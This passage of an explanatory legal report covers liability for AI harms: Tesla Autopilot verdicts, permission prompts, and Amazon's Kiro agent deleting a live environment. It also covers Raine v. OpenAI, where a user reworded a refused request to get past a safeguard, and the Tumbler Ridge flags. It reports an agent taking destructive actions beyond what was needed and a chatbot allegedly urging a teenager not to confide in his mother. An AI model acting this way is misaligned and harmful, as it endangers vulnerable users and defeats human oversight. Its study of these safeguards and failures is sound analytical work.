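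In Benavides, the parties agreed that Autopilot was on to some degree, and the recovered data showed what the car had detected. The claimants also didn't need to prove a malfunction. They could accept that Autopilot worked as Tesla intended and argue that Tesla should have designed it differently. The Molander jury, however, had to decide whether that particular car was faulty.

The victims' position also mattered. Hsu had received Tesla's warnings herself, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had no chance to heed any. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states. But an innocent victim isn't enough to win. The Molander passengers weren't driving either, and they lost. Marquette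 Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* overlooks them when it describes Benavides as the first of these cases with a third-party victim.

Three verdicts are too few to show how juries generally treat warnings, especially since Tesla can settle the cases it fears most. According to Marquette Law School, Tesla settled on the eve of trial with the family of Walter Huang, who had been playing a game on his phone when he crashed.

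### Permission prompts and safer designs

A guard on a saw protects even a distracted worker, while a warning label works only if the worker reads it. A permission prompt holds the command until somebody answers, as a guard would, but once people click "yes" by habit, it works like a label and protects them only if they stop and read it. Anthropic's study found that most testers clicked through even when the command was dangerous, so a developer would have difficulty arguing that it had designed out the risk with prompts alone.

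The same habit can help the developer when a user complains about a prompt's wording. If the user says that a clearer prompt would have stopped them, the developer can rebut the presumption that they would have heeded it by producing a log of 400 approvals at two seconds each. A claimant with that kind of record does better to challenge the design.

The obvious alternative design is an automated check that blocks dangerous commands without relying on anyone's attention. To count as an alternative, it must have been practical at the time and make the product safer overall. Anthropic's check did far better than the testers, but it also missed some dangerous actions in real sessions. A claimant's best argument is therefore that the developer should have added a check while keeping the prompts, since replacing them could make a careful user less safe.

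The parties are also likely to dispute which date's standards apply. Tesla could insist on the standards of 2019 because it built the car that year. An agent's developer may change the software every week, so a court would have to decide whether "when the maker built it" means the first release or the version that ran on the day of the accident. The later date seems fairer where the developer controls the updates and could have added the check. A competitor's working product is good evidence that a design was feasible, though other developers can still argue that one company's feature isn't an industry standard, as Tesla did about Cadillac's.

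Deployers sometimes decline a safer design. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus company had chosen not to buy an optional reversing alarm, and a reversing bus hit one of its drivers in the company's yard. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because the buyer knew the product and the option well, some normal uses were reasonably safe without the alarm, and the buyer was in the better position to judge its own needs. By the same reasoning, an administrator who disables an automated check for a whole company takes over much of the developer's responsibility, if the developer explained what the check does. The argument is much weaker against an individual who installs a coding agent at home and never learns that the check exists.

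Making deletions reversible may be safer than any approval process. If, as before, 20 of the reviewer's daily flags in the worked case concern deletions and 4% of these are real dangers, there are 0.8 dangerous deletions a day, with expected losses of $40,000. Even a reviewer who catches nine in ten leaves expected losses of $4,000 a day. If the deployer could keep deleted records recoverable for 30 days at a cost of $100 a day, failing to do so would be hard to justify, however good the approval prompts were. The developer could help by making the agent move records to a recoverable folder by default.

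Product liability might not apply to the worked case. American courts generally leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law, and a software contract often limits what the vendor must pay. Courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Even where strict liability doesn't apply, a negligence claim would raise many of the same questions about what precautions were reasonable.

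### Blaming the AI

A company might also try to blame the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that another person was at fault. A deployer in the worked case therefore couldn't defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could say that the reviewer approved the deletion. The law may lead companies to put more effort into blaming people.

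The EU's AI Act makes that harder for high-risk systems by imposing duties on the companies that provide and deploy them. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the machine. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

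A reviewer with more flags than time to check them could argue that the deployer hadn't provided that support. The duty about automation bias is less useful, because Skitka's students knew the computer could be wrong and still followed it. The EU postponed both articles to December 2027 or later. A general coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway, so the worked case probably wouldn't come under either.

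### Permissions that the organisation granted

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December 2025, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The sources said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. They also said another Amazon AI tool had been involved in a second outage.

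Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The incident affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS entirely false. It had also told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

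The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and the access controls may have been too permissive. Amazon's rebuttal contained no log entries, so outsiders can't tell whether Kiro asked before deleting anything, or what the engineer saw if it did. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but neither account gives any evidence about whether a person would have chosen to.

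"User error" is also a poor description of a permission that was broader than expected. Organisations decide what their staff's accounts can do, and unless this engineer had set up the access, whoever did was at least partly responsible for the mistake. Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which supports this reading because only the organisation could impose that control.

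Blaming an employee does little to help a deployer in court, because the employer is normally liable anyway, but it can help a vendor more. Amazon both built and deployed Kiro, so the fault stayed within Amazon whichever account was right. If the engineer had worked for a customer, calling the incident "user error" would have shifted the blame from Amazon to that customer.

An investigator can test such a claim by finding out who granted each permission, who asked for it, and whether the job required it. In the worked case, the reviewer approved one deletion, but somebody else had given the agent permission to delete customer records. If the agent's job was only to correct billing addresses, the decision to grant that permission needs to be explained before the reviewer's approval.

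## Reading model refusals and internal flags as evidence

The reviewer in the worked case saw the 61st flag, but most chatbot conversations take place without any employee of the developer watching. The main records left are the messages, the model's refusals, and any flags the developer's software put on them.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a dangerous question, and the model declines and gives the number of a helpline. Four minutes later the user rewords the question, the model answers, and someone is harmed. Lawyers for both sides could cite the log accurately. The developer's lawyer would use the refusal to show that the user was warned and went on regardless. The victim's lawyer would use it to show that the developer's software could detect the danger, and would use both entries to show that the safeguard failed as soon as the wording changed.

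Proving that the developer had notice is harder. A flag proves that software gave a message a high score, but it isn't obvious that a company knows whatever its software detects. If it did, it would know about every false alarm in its systems. But if only employees' knowledge counted, a company could avoid notice by making sure that nobody read the flags. Negligence law partly avoids this problem because it also counts what the company should have known. A long run of similar flags on one account is much better evidence of that than a single flag.

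### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims.

The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image and flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents also say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse to supply the text of a copyrighted book.

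OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. The company also said he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he used it. Gizmodo adds that OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules, which required a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

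Both counts can be true, and each side can use the other's.

| Record | How it helps the family | How it helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 377 flagged messages | The software detected signs of danger for months, and OpenAI did nothing | 196 of them scored 50% or less, and a flag marks what a message is about, not how much danger its author is in |
| More than 100 referrals to help | The model picked up the danger more than 100 times and kept talking | He heard many times where to get help |
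| A score of 0% for the last image he sent | The software judged the image without the months of messages before it | The software raised no alarm about that image |
| An answer that followed a refusal | The chatbot had itself suggested the explanation that got him an answer | He got round a safeguard, against the rules |

OpenAI has publicly relied on the referrals and the rule against bypassing safeguards. The other two entries in the last column are arguments it could make.

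The low scores are a weaker defense for OpenAI than they seem. If the scores were true probabilities, about 100 of the 181 messages that scored above 50% would have concerned self-harm, even if every score was at the bottom of its range (158 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.9). A student writing an essay on suicide might set off a few flags, but probably not 20 a week. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that the software is up to 99.8% accurate, but we can infer little from that figure about what share of its flags are correct.

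The family presents the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but the complaint doesn't explain how the family obtained them so early in the lawsuit. OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation software, so someone could have run the messages through it after the death. In that case the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it did detect while he was alive. OpenAI's internal records should show whether its systems produced the scores at the time.

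A count of referrals also leaves out what the chatbot said next. The Raines say it repeatedly suggested getting help and then carried on with the subject. They also allege that two weeks before his death it advised him not to open up to his mother about his pain. One reply like that could undo the effect of many referrals without reducing OpenAI's count. An investigator should read the next few messages after each referral. Outsiders can't do this, because OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. PC Gamer quotes the company's complaint that the family had used "selective portions" of the chats.

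The family's testing evidence is good evidence that GPT-4o's safeguard was inconsistent, but it doesn't alone prove that OpenAI knew this before the death. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model he used, with single questions, it scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. In tests with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5%. At that rate, the safeguard would fail in at least one of ten such conversations about 95% of the time, if the conversations were independent. The complaint takes the lower figure from a document that OpenAI published in August 2025, four months after the death.

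The family later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI's guidelines had required its models to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, and that the company removed this requirement five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024. If OpenAI's documents confirm this, the lack of refusals was a decision rather than a malfunction, though not necessarily a bad one. The comparison with copyright shows that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, but cutting off somebody in a crisis might harm them, unlike refusing a request for song lyrics. The family's case is stronger on what the chatbot allegedly said when it continued, and on the lack of any referral to a person at OpenAI.

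OpenAI's argument about its rules is its weakest. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm does little to protect a person who is already thinking about it, and OpenAI can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee such use, because it had built software to detect it. The rule about parents has a similar weakness, because ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that the user was 16.

*Raine* was still pending in December 2026. *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped 12 wrongful death suits in February 2026 and paused them until a trial judge took over. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by 1 December.

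Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* describes a related federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge refused to dismiss the suit or pause it in favour of the state cases, but the ruling concerned which court should hear the claims rather than whether they were right. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, so the states may be able to use a record of flags and failed refusals without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

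### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. She injured about two dozen other people. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Raine complaint doesn't identify any employee who saw the flags. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI clearly did look at the account. The company has said it considered alerting the police, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). The dispute is over what they concluded and who made the decision.

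Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April 2026 and 30 more on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) sets out most of the allegations and OpenAI's response.

| Point | What OpenAI has said | What the claimants allege |
|---|---|---|
| The account in June 2025 | It banned the account over problematic conversations | Its software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" |
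| The police | It considered telling them but did not | Its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police |
| Who decided | Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had no part in the decision, and neither did public relations concerns | Lehane's team overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |
| The second account | The shooter opened one, and OpenAI found out only after the attack | OpenAI failed to act on it |

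The staff recommendation, the most damaging point, remains an allegation. A Canadian lawyer's blog post, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (kylaleelawyer, 2026), presents it as fact, and it may well be true. OpenAI's denial doesn't clearly address it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that the investigators report to him and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He also called the decisions difficult, but in his published remarks he didn't say whether the investigators wanted to call the police.

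There is less evidence so far for the claim about Lehane. One complaint makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when their client believes something but has no first-hand knowledge of it. The company's messages from June 2025 should show who recommended what and who replied. OpenAI may be liable whoever made the decision, but who made it could matter greatly for punitive damages, because an executive keeping quiet to protect the company's image would be much worse than a trained investigator misjudging a threat.

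Both accounts of the staff's view could be true under OpenAI's stated threshold. In April 2026 the company wrote that it tells the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The claimants say that the investigators found the threat credible. If the same threshold applied in June 2025, managers could have agreed and still decided that the threat wasn't imminent. The eight months that passed before the attack don't show that such a decision was right, since nobody knew in June when the attack would come. An investigator would want the written rule in force that month and examples of cases that OpenAI did refer to the police.

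The ban shows that a person or some software thought the user had broken OpenAI's rules. It doesn't prove that OpenAI expected an attack, because people can break those rules without being likely to shoot anyone. But it does rule out the defence that the company had overlooked the account.

In April Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He confirmed that OpenAI hadn't contacted the police, but he didn't concede that it had a legal duty to do so or that a call would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's Apology Act prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. The federal rules of evidence, which govern the San Francisco suits, have no equivalent, so whether a jury hears the apology could depend on which court hears the case.

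OpenAI wants the suits moved to British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports its argument that the witnesses and records are there and that the case concerns local policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. This argument is fair on causation, because a court would need to know what the police would have done with a report, but it is weak on the flag, because the records of who saw it and what they decided are presumably OpenAI's own. The move could also greatly reduce the families' damages, because British Columbia's law sharply limits what anyone can recover for the death of a child. No ruling on the motions had been reported by early December.

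The province has sued as well. *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026) reports that the attorney general announced the suit on 21 September. The province wants to recover its own costs, including a replacement school.

### The duty to warn other people

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient at a university clinic in Berkeley told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient, and they held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then asked the police to return the psychologist's letter, ordered all copies and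 the therapy notes destroyed, and directed that nobody take further steps to detain the patient. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later the patient killed her.

California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. It let the claim against the therapists go forward even though one of them had told the police.

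California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The same court found no duty to warn because he hadn't threatened a specific child. A later statute makes therapists liable only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If the June 2025 messages didn't identify a person or a school, even a California therapist might have had no duty to report them.

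One of the Raines' complaints is that OpenAI never notified them, but *Tarasoff* would be of little use to them on this point. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court held that *Tarasoff* did not require a psychiatrist to warn parents about a patient's risk of suicide, though it accepted that a psychiatrist could be liable for careless treatment.

Canadian law might be more favourable to the Tumbler Ridge claimants on the facts. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a man's plans to kill prostitutes in one Vancouver neighbourhood, even though lawyer-client privilege protected the information. The court required a clear, serious and imminent danger, but said that the danger could be to an identifiable group, and that a threat could be urgent even if the violence was some time away. On that reading, a credible plan for a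 school shooting might qualify eight months ahead. But the case covered only when a professional is allowed to disclose a danger, and according to kylaleelawyer, no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has a duty to do so.

The argument for extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies is based on what the companies know. If the allegations are right, OpenAI's investigators had read detailed plans that the police, the school and possibly the family had not seen, and a phone call would have taken little effort. OpenAI also already refers some users to the police, so it can't easily argue that it can't assess threats. Tim Marple, a former member of its investigations team, wants mandatory reporting laws because, he told Bond, the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it."

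Opponents can reply that a chatbot company, unlike a therapist, hasn't examined the user or agreed to treat them, and may know only a username and some messages. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and worried that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. He also thinks these lawsuits are really about free speech.

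Privacy is a serious objection too. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a report would give the police a record of thoughts that most of them would never have acted on. Justice William Clark argued similarly in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who expected their therapists to report them would hold back or stay away, and that the untreated ones might be more violent. Some evidence supports this. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5%, although comparisons between states can't rule out every other cause.

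The number of false flags may be the biggest practical difficulty. Because attacks are so rare, most reports would probably concern people who would never have attacked anyone, and a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can itself go badly. The claimants' own theory of motive supports this objection. According to Jones and Jones, reporting for Reuters, the claimants allege that OpenAI kept quiet because a referral would have exposed how many conversations about violence take place on ChatGPT. If the number is very large, OpenAI had a reason to hide it, but the police also couldn't have investigated every conversation.

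A narrower duty would avoid much of this difficulty. It would begin only when a trained person had read the messages and concluded that a particular user posed a credible threat to others. Companies would not send the police flags that reviewers had dismissed as false, and far fewer people would lose privacy. OpenAI would have breached this duty if the claimants' account is correct, but might not have if its own account is, depending on what the investigators concluded. However, the narrower duty would give companies a reason to review fewer accounts.

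### Questions to ask about a refusal or a flag

An investigator needs to know how many similar flags proved harmless, and a shared label is not enough to make flags similar. In the Raine case, the right comparison is with other accounts that had 20 or more self-harm flags a week, not with every message that set off a flag. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it is with other accounts that investigators wanted to refer to the police, if they did want to refer this one. Only OpenAI has the data to work out either number, so a court may have to order it to do so. Even then, it is hard to establish that a flag was harmless, because the company can count the flagged users who later appeared in the news, but most suicide attempts and abandoned plans for violence are never reported.

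Whether a person saw the flag affects both notice and whom to blame. If nobody saw the Raine flags, the investigator should question the people who decided to let software alone handle them, and ask whether anybody had proposed human review and what it would have cost. If the company's own investigators did recommend calling the police about Tumbler Ridge, they did their part, and the incident investigator should turn to whoever rejected the recommendation.

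What that person or system could have done also matters. A model in a conversation can refuse, give a helpline number or stop. Only people, or software that the company has connected to the outside world, can alert a parent or the police. If a log records that the model gave a helpline number 100 times, the model may therefore have done all that its developer allowed. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI was able to look for other accounts belonging to the user it had just banned. OpenAI says it didn't know about the second account, so an investigator should ask whether that account shared an email address, phone number or device with the first.

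Persistence after a refusal or ban is the hardest evidence to judge. If a hacker rewords a refused request five times, the repetition is good evidence of intent, but in a suicidal teenager it may be a symptom of the danger the safeguard was supposed to address, and using it against him treats his illness as misconduct. Opening a second account after a ban looks more deliberate, but many banned users probably just want the product back, so what the shooter wrote in her second account matters more than the fact that she opened it.

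The messages can help to separate intent from vulnerability. An investigator should check the user's age, the hours and volume of use, any statements of distress, whether the user or the chatbot came up with the excuse that worked, and whether the user acted on the referrals. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that, in his last weeks, Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. OpenAI offers this in its defence, perhaps to suggest that others had a chance to help. But it also suggests that he did at least some of what the referrals recommended, which makes it harder to say he ignored more than 100 warnings.

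## Dividing blame among the parties

An investigator can conclude that the reviewer, the deployer and the developer were all at fault without knowing how much each should pay. American courts usually ask a jury to assign each party a percentage of the fault. How much each party then owes depends on state law, so the same verdict can cost a company nothing in one state and the whole loss in another.

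### One loss under several rules

Suppose a customer in the worked case bears the whole $50,000 loss and sues both companies, and the court allows the claim even though the loss is purely financial. The jury puts 10% of the fault on the reviewer, 70% on the deployer and 20% on the developer. These figures are provisional. The deployer is liable for its reviewer's share as well as its own, 80% in all.

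Comparative fault divides responsibility by percentage. Under its simplest form, each defendant owes only its own share, so the deployer owes $40,000 and the developer $10,000. Florida uses this rule for negligence and product claims (Florida Senate, *Comparative fault*, 2025), which is why Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation in Benavides. If the deployer goes bankrupt, the customer collects only the developer's $10,000.

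Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $50,000 from either company, however small that company's share of the fault. If the deployer goes bankrupt, the developer bears the loss instead of the customer. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* lists pure joint and several liability as one of three methods that American states use.

Contribution is the right of a defendant who has paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. English judges refused to allow it in 1799, and Florida followed them until 1975, according to *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 1998). Many states have adopted at least part of a 1955 model law. Under that law, the defendants share the loss equally, according to Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors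 Act (1955)*, and an employer and its employee count as one share. Florida's version divides the loss by fault.

| Rule, if the customer collects from the developer wherever possible | Deployer pays in the end | Developer pays in the end | Customer loses if the deployer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, each pays its own share | $40,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several, no contribution | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
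| Joint and several, contribution in equal shares | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, contribution by fault | $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

Some states mix the rules. In California, each defendant pays only its own share for harms such as humiliation. But if a defective product caused the damage, every company in its chain of distribution can be jointly responsible for all of it, according to a 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams, which notes that the state's courts disagree about this. If a court treats the software as a product, a company that sells a coding agent built on someone else's model might be in the same chain as the model's developer.

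A claimant's own fault can reduce or bar recovery. If the deployer bears the $50,000 loss and sues the developer, the deployer would recover nothing in Florida because the jury found it 80% at fault. Florida bars recovery by claimants who are more than 50% at fault for their own harm. In a state without that bar, the deployer would recover $10,000, unless the software contract ruled it out.

Florida also lets a defendant blame someone who hasn't been sued. If the customer sues only the developer, the developer can ask the jury to assign fault to the deployer. It must name the deployer early and prove the deployer's fault at trial, and for that proof it needs the deployer's override log. Each percentage point of fault the jury assigns to the deployer reduces the damages the developer owes.

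### The Cali air crash

After American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard, a jury divided fault between the airline, whose crew had entered a wrong command into the flight computer, and the companies that supplied the computer and its data.

The FAA's *American Airlines Flight 965, N651AA* describes how typing a single letter sent the aircraft off course. The flight was about two hours late, and the pilots accepted an offer to land straight in from the north, which left them little time to prepare. They wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their paper chart identified as "R", so one of them typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer listed 12 beacons, nearest first, but Rozo wasn't among them because the database stored it only under its full name. The pilot picked the first entry, Romeo, a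 beacon more than 130 miles away, and the autopilot turned the aircraft towards the mountains.

The airline required pilots to verify such an entry and get the other pilot's agreement. Colombian investigators, whose findings the FAA publishes, concluded that the pilot did neither. They also found that nobody had told the crew that "R" meant different beacons on the chart and in the computer, although one supplier had provided both. After about a minute the crew noticed something was wrong and turned back, but they kept descending.

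The ground-proximity alarm sounded 13 seconds before impact. The pilots reacted immediately, adding full power and climbing as steeply as the aircraft could manage. But they had extended the speed brakes earlier to descend faster, and they left them out. The aircraft hit the mountain about 100 feet below the ridge. Tests by Boeing couldn't settle whether retracting the brakes would have saved it, and the Colombian investigators found that the cockpit gave the pilots too few cues that the brakes were still extended. (The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999) puts the alarm about 30 seconds before the crash, but the times on the cockpit recording support 13.)

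The pilots obeyed the alarm, but this helped them little in court because the case against them rested on earlier warning signs. They had been openly confused about their position, and American's training had told them to stop descending whenever they were unsure of it. In 1997 Judge Stanley Marcus held that no reasonable jury could find anything less than wilful misconduct. He relied partly on a warning in the training material that most aircraft that had hit mountains in Latin America did so because their crews apparently didn't know where they were.

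The appeals court overturned that ruling in 1999. The treaty governing international flights, as clarified while the case was on appeal, required proof that the crew actually knew harm was likely, and the court left that question to a jury. A general warning in a training course is good evidence of what a pilot should know, but weaker evidence of what he realised on a particular night. Likewise, if a reviewer once viewed a slide about dangerous deletions, that is good evidence of what they should know, but weaker evidence of what they realised during a particular review.

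The appeals court also held that Florida's percentages did not limit what American owed its passengers. While passengers' cases were still pending, the airline sought contribution from Jeppesen, which supplied the charts and the database, and Honeywell, which supplied the flight computer. The suppliers argued that a wilful wrongdoer has no right to contribution. In 1998 a judge let the claim proceed, partly because American was liable only for its pilots' conduct and the record contained no evidence that the airline itself had done wrong.

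American admitted that its crew's mistakes were the main cause. According to Flight International, it also said that the suppliers had known about the defect for years without correcting or announcing it. The suppliers answered that the pilots could have called up the beacon correctly. In 2000 the jury assigned 75% of the responsibility to American, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell, according to CBS News' *Jury*. By then the airline and its insurers had paid victims and their families about $300 million. The jury's percentages would divide that into $225 million, $51 million and $24 million, though the court still had to hold hearings on what the suppliers owed.

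The Colombian investigators had named four probable causes, all failures by the crew, and listed the mismatched names only as a contributing factor. The jury still assigned a quarter of the fault to the suppliers. A developer may therefore still be found partly at fault when a safety report names the reviewer's approval as the probable cause.

The verdict gives less guidance on dividing fault between a worker and an employer, because it assigned 75% of the fault to the pilots and the airline together. As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have divided fault between an AI agent's reviewer and its deployer. Courts seldom need to, since the deployer pays the damages for both. The division matters more to an employer deciding whether to discipline a reviewer. It could also reach a court if the reviewer worked for an outside contractor, because the two companies would then have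 separate insurers and strong reasons to dispute their shares of the fault.

### A formula for responsibility and blame

Juries assign percentages of fault without showing how they reached them. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), proposes definitions that let anyone calculate degrees of both, provided they agree on what caused what.

A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

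responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. Someone who did not help to cause the outcome has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

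A party's degree of blame is its average responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which one it is. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

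In the worked case, suppose that a second reviewer would have caught the deletion and that making deletions recoverable would have prevented the loss. Changing any one of three things would then have prevented it: the reviewer's approval, the deployer's decision to give one person all the flags, or the developer's decision to make deletions permanent. So k is 0 and all three parties have a responsibility of 1, as does the customer who handed over the records. The measure can't rank people whose acts were all necessary, and nearly everyone's act is necessary when a chain of safeguards fails.

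The measure does separate people when their acts were redundant, though not always sensibly. If two reviewers approved the deletion and either approval was enough to run it, each has a responsibility of 1/2. With ten such reviewers, the figure falls to 1/10. A company could therefore lower everyone's responsibility by collecting signatures from people who had no power to stop anything.

The parties in the worked case deserve different amounts of blame because they knew different things. The reviewer has time to check 72 flags properly each day. If the other 28 go through unchecked, and a proper check always catches a danger, the chance that at least one danger gets through each day is 1 − 0.99^28, or about 25%. We have to invent the developer's figure, so we assume it expected 1 customer in 20 to use the agent this way and lose records.

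| Party and act | Responsibility | What the party knew beforehand | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves the 61st flag | 1 | 1 flag in 100 is dangerous | 1% |
| The same, if the reviewer knew that deletions were riskier | 1 | 1 deletion in 25 is dangerous | 4% |
| Deployer gives one person 100 flags for the day | 1 | 28 go unchecked, and 1 in 100 is dangerous | 25% |
| Developer makes deletions permanent | 1 | 1 customer in 20 will lose records | 5% |

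These figures are not shares of the loss, so they needn't add up to 100%. They also depend on how the investigator describes each act. The reviewer's 1% is for a single click, while the deployer's 25% is for a whole day. A reviewer who knew the odds and let all 28 flags through would also have a 25% degree of blame for the day. That reviewer and the manager differ in their alternatives, because the manager could have hired help for far less than the expected losses, while the reviewer could only have left the 28 flags unanswered.

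Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave alternatives and intentions out of their definitions, and say that moral judgments need both. The definitions also ignore duty, so they don't account for the fact that the reviewer was paid to guard against the deployer's agent, while the customer had no duty to do so.

The parties can even dispute what knowledge to use when assigning blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor knew, but high if it is based on what the medical literature and a blood pressure test would have shown. In the worked case, a lawyer for the customer would argue that five minutes' reading would have revealed the danger, which brings the reviewer's blame close to 100%. The reviewer's lawyer would reply that nobody could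 spend five minutes on every flag. A court can use the formula to identify what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

A recent proposal for automated cyber-defence puts duty back in. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, score how accountable a deployer is for an action its agent took:

score = α × (1 if the action was outside authorised limits) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if the deployer failed a due-care check)

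P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time. The due-care checks cover measures such as tamper-evident logs and rehearsed recovery. If the deletion was within the agent's limits, P was 0.72, and nobody had rehearsed restoring the records, then the deployer's score is 0.28β + γ. The hardest part of the judgment is choosing the weights α, β and γ, which is left to policymakers. Kang and colleagues present the formula as a way to organise evidence and say that it doesn't compute damages.

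### Dividing the loss by what each party added

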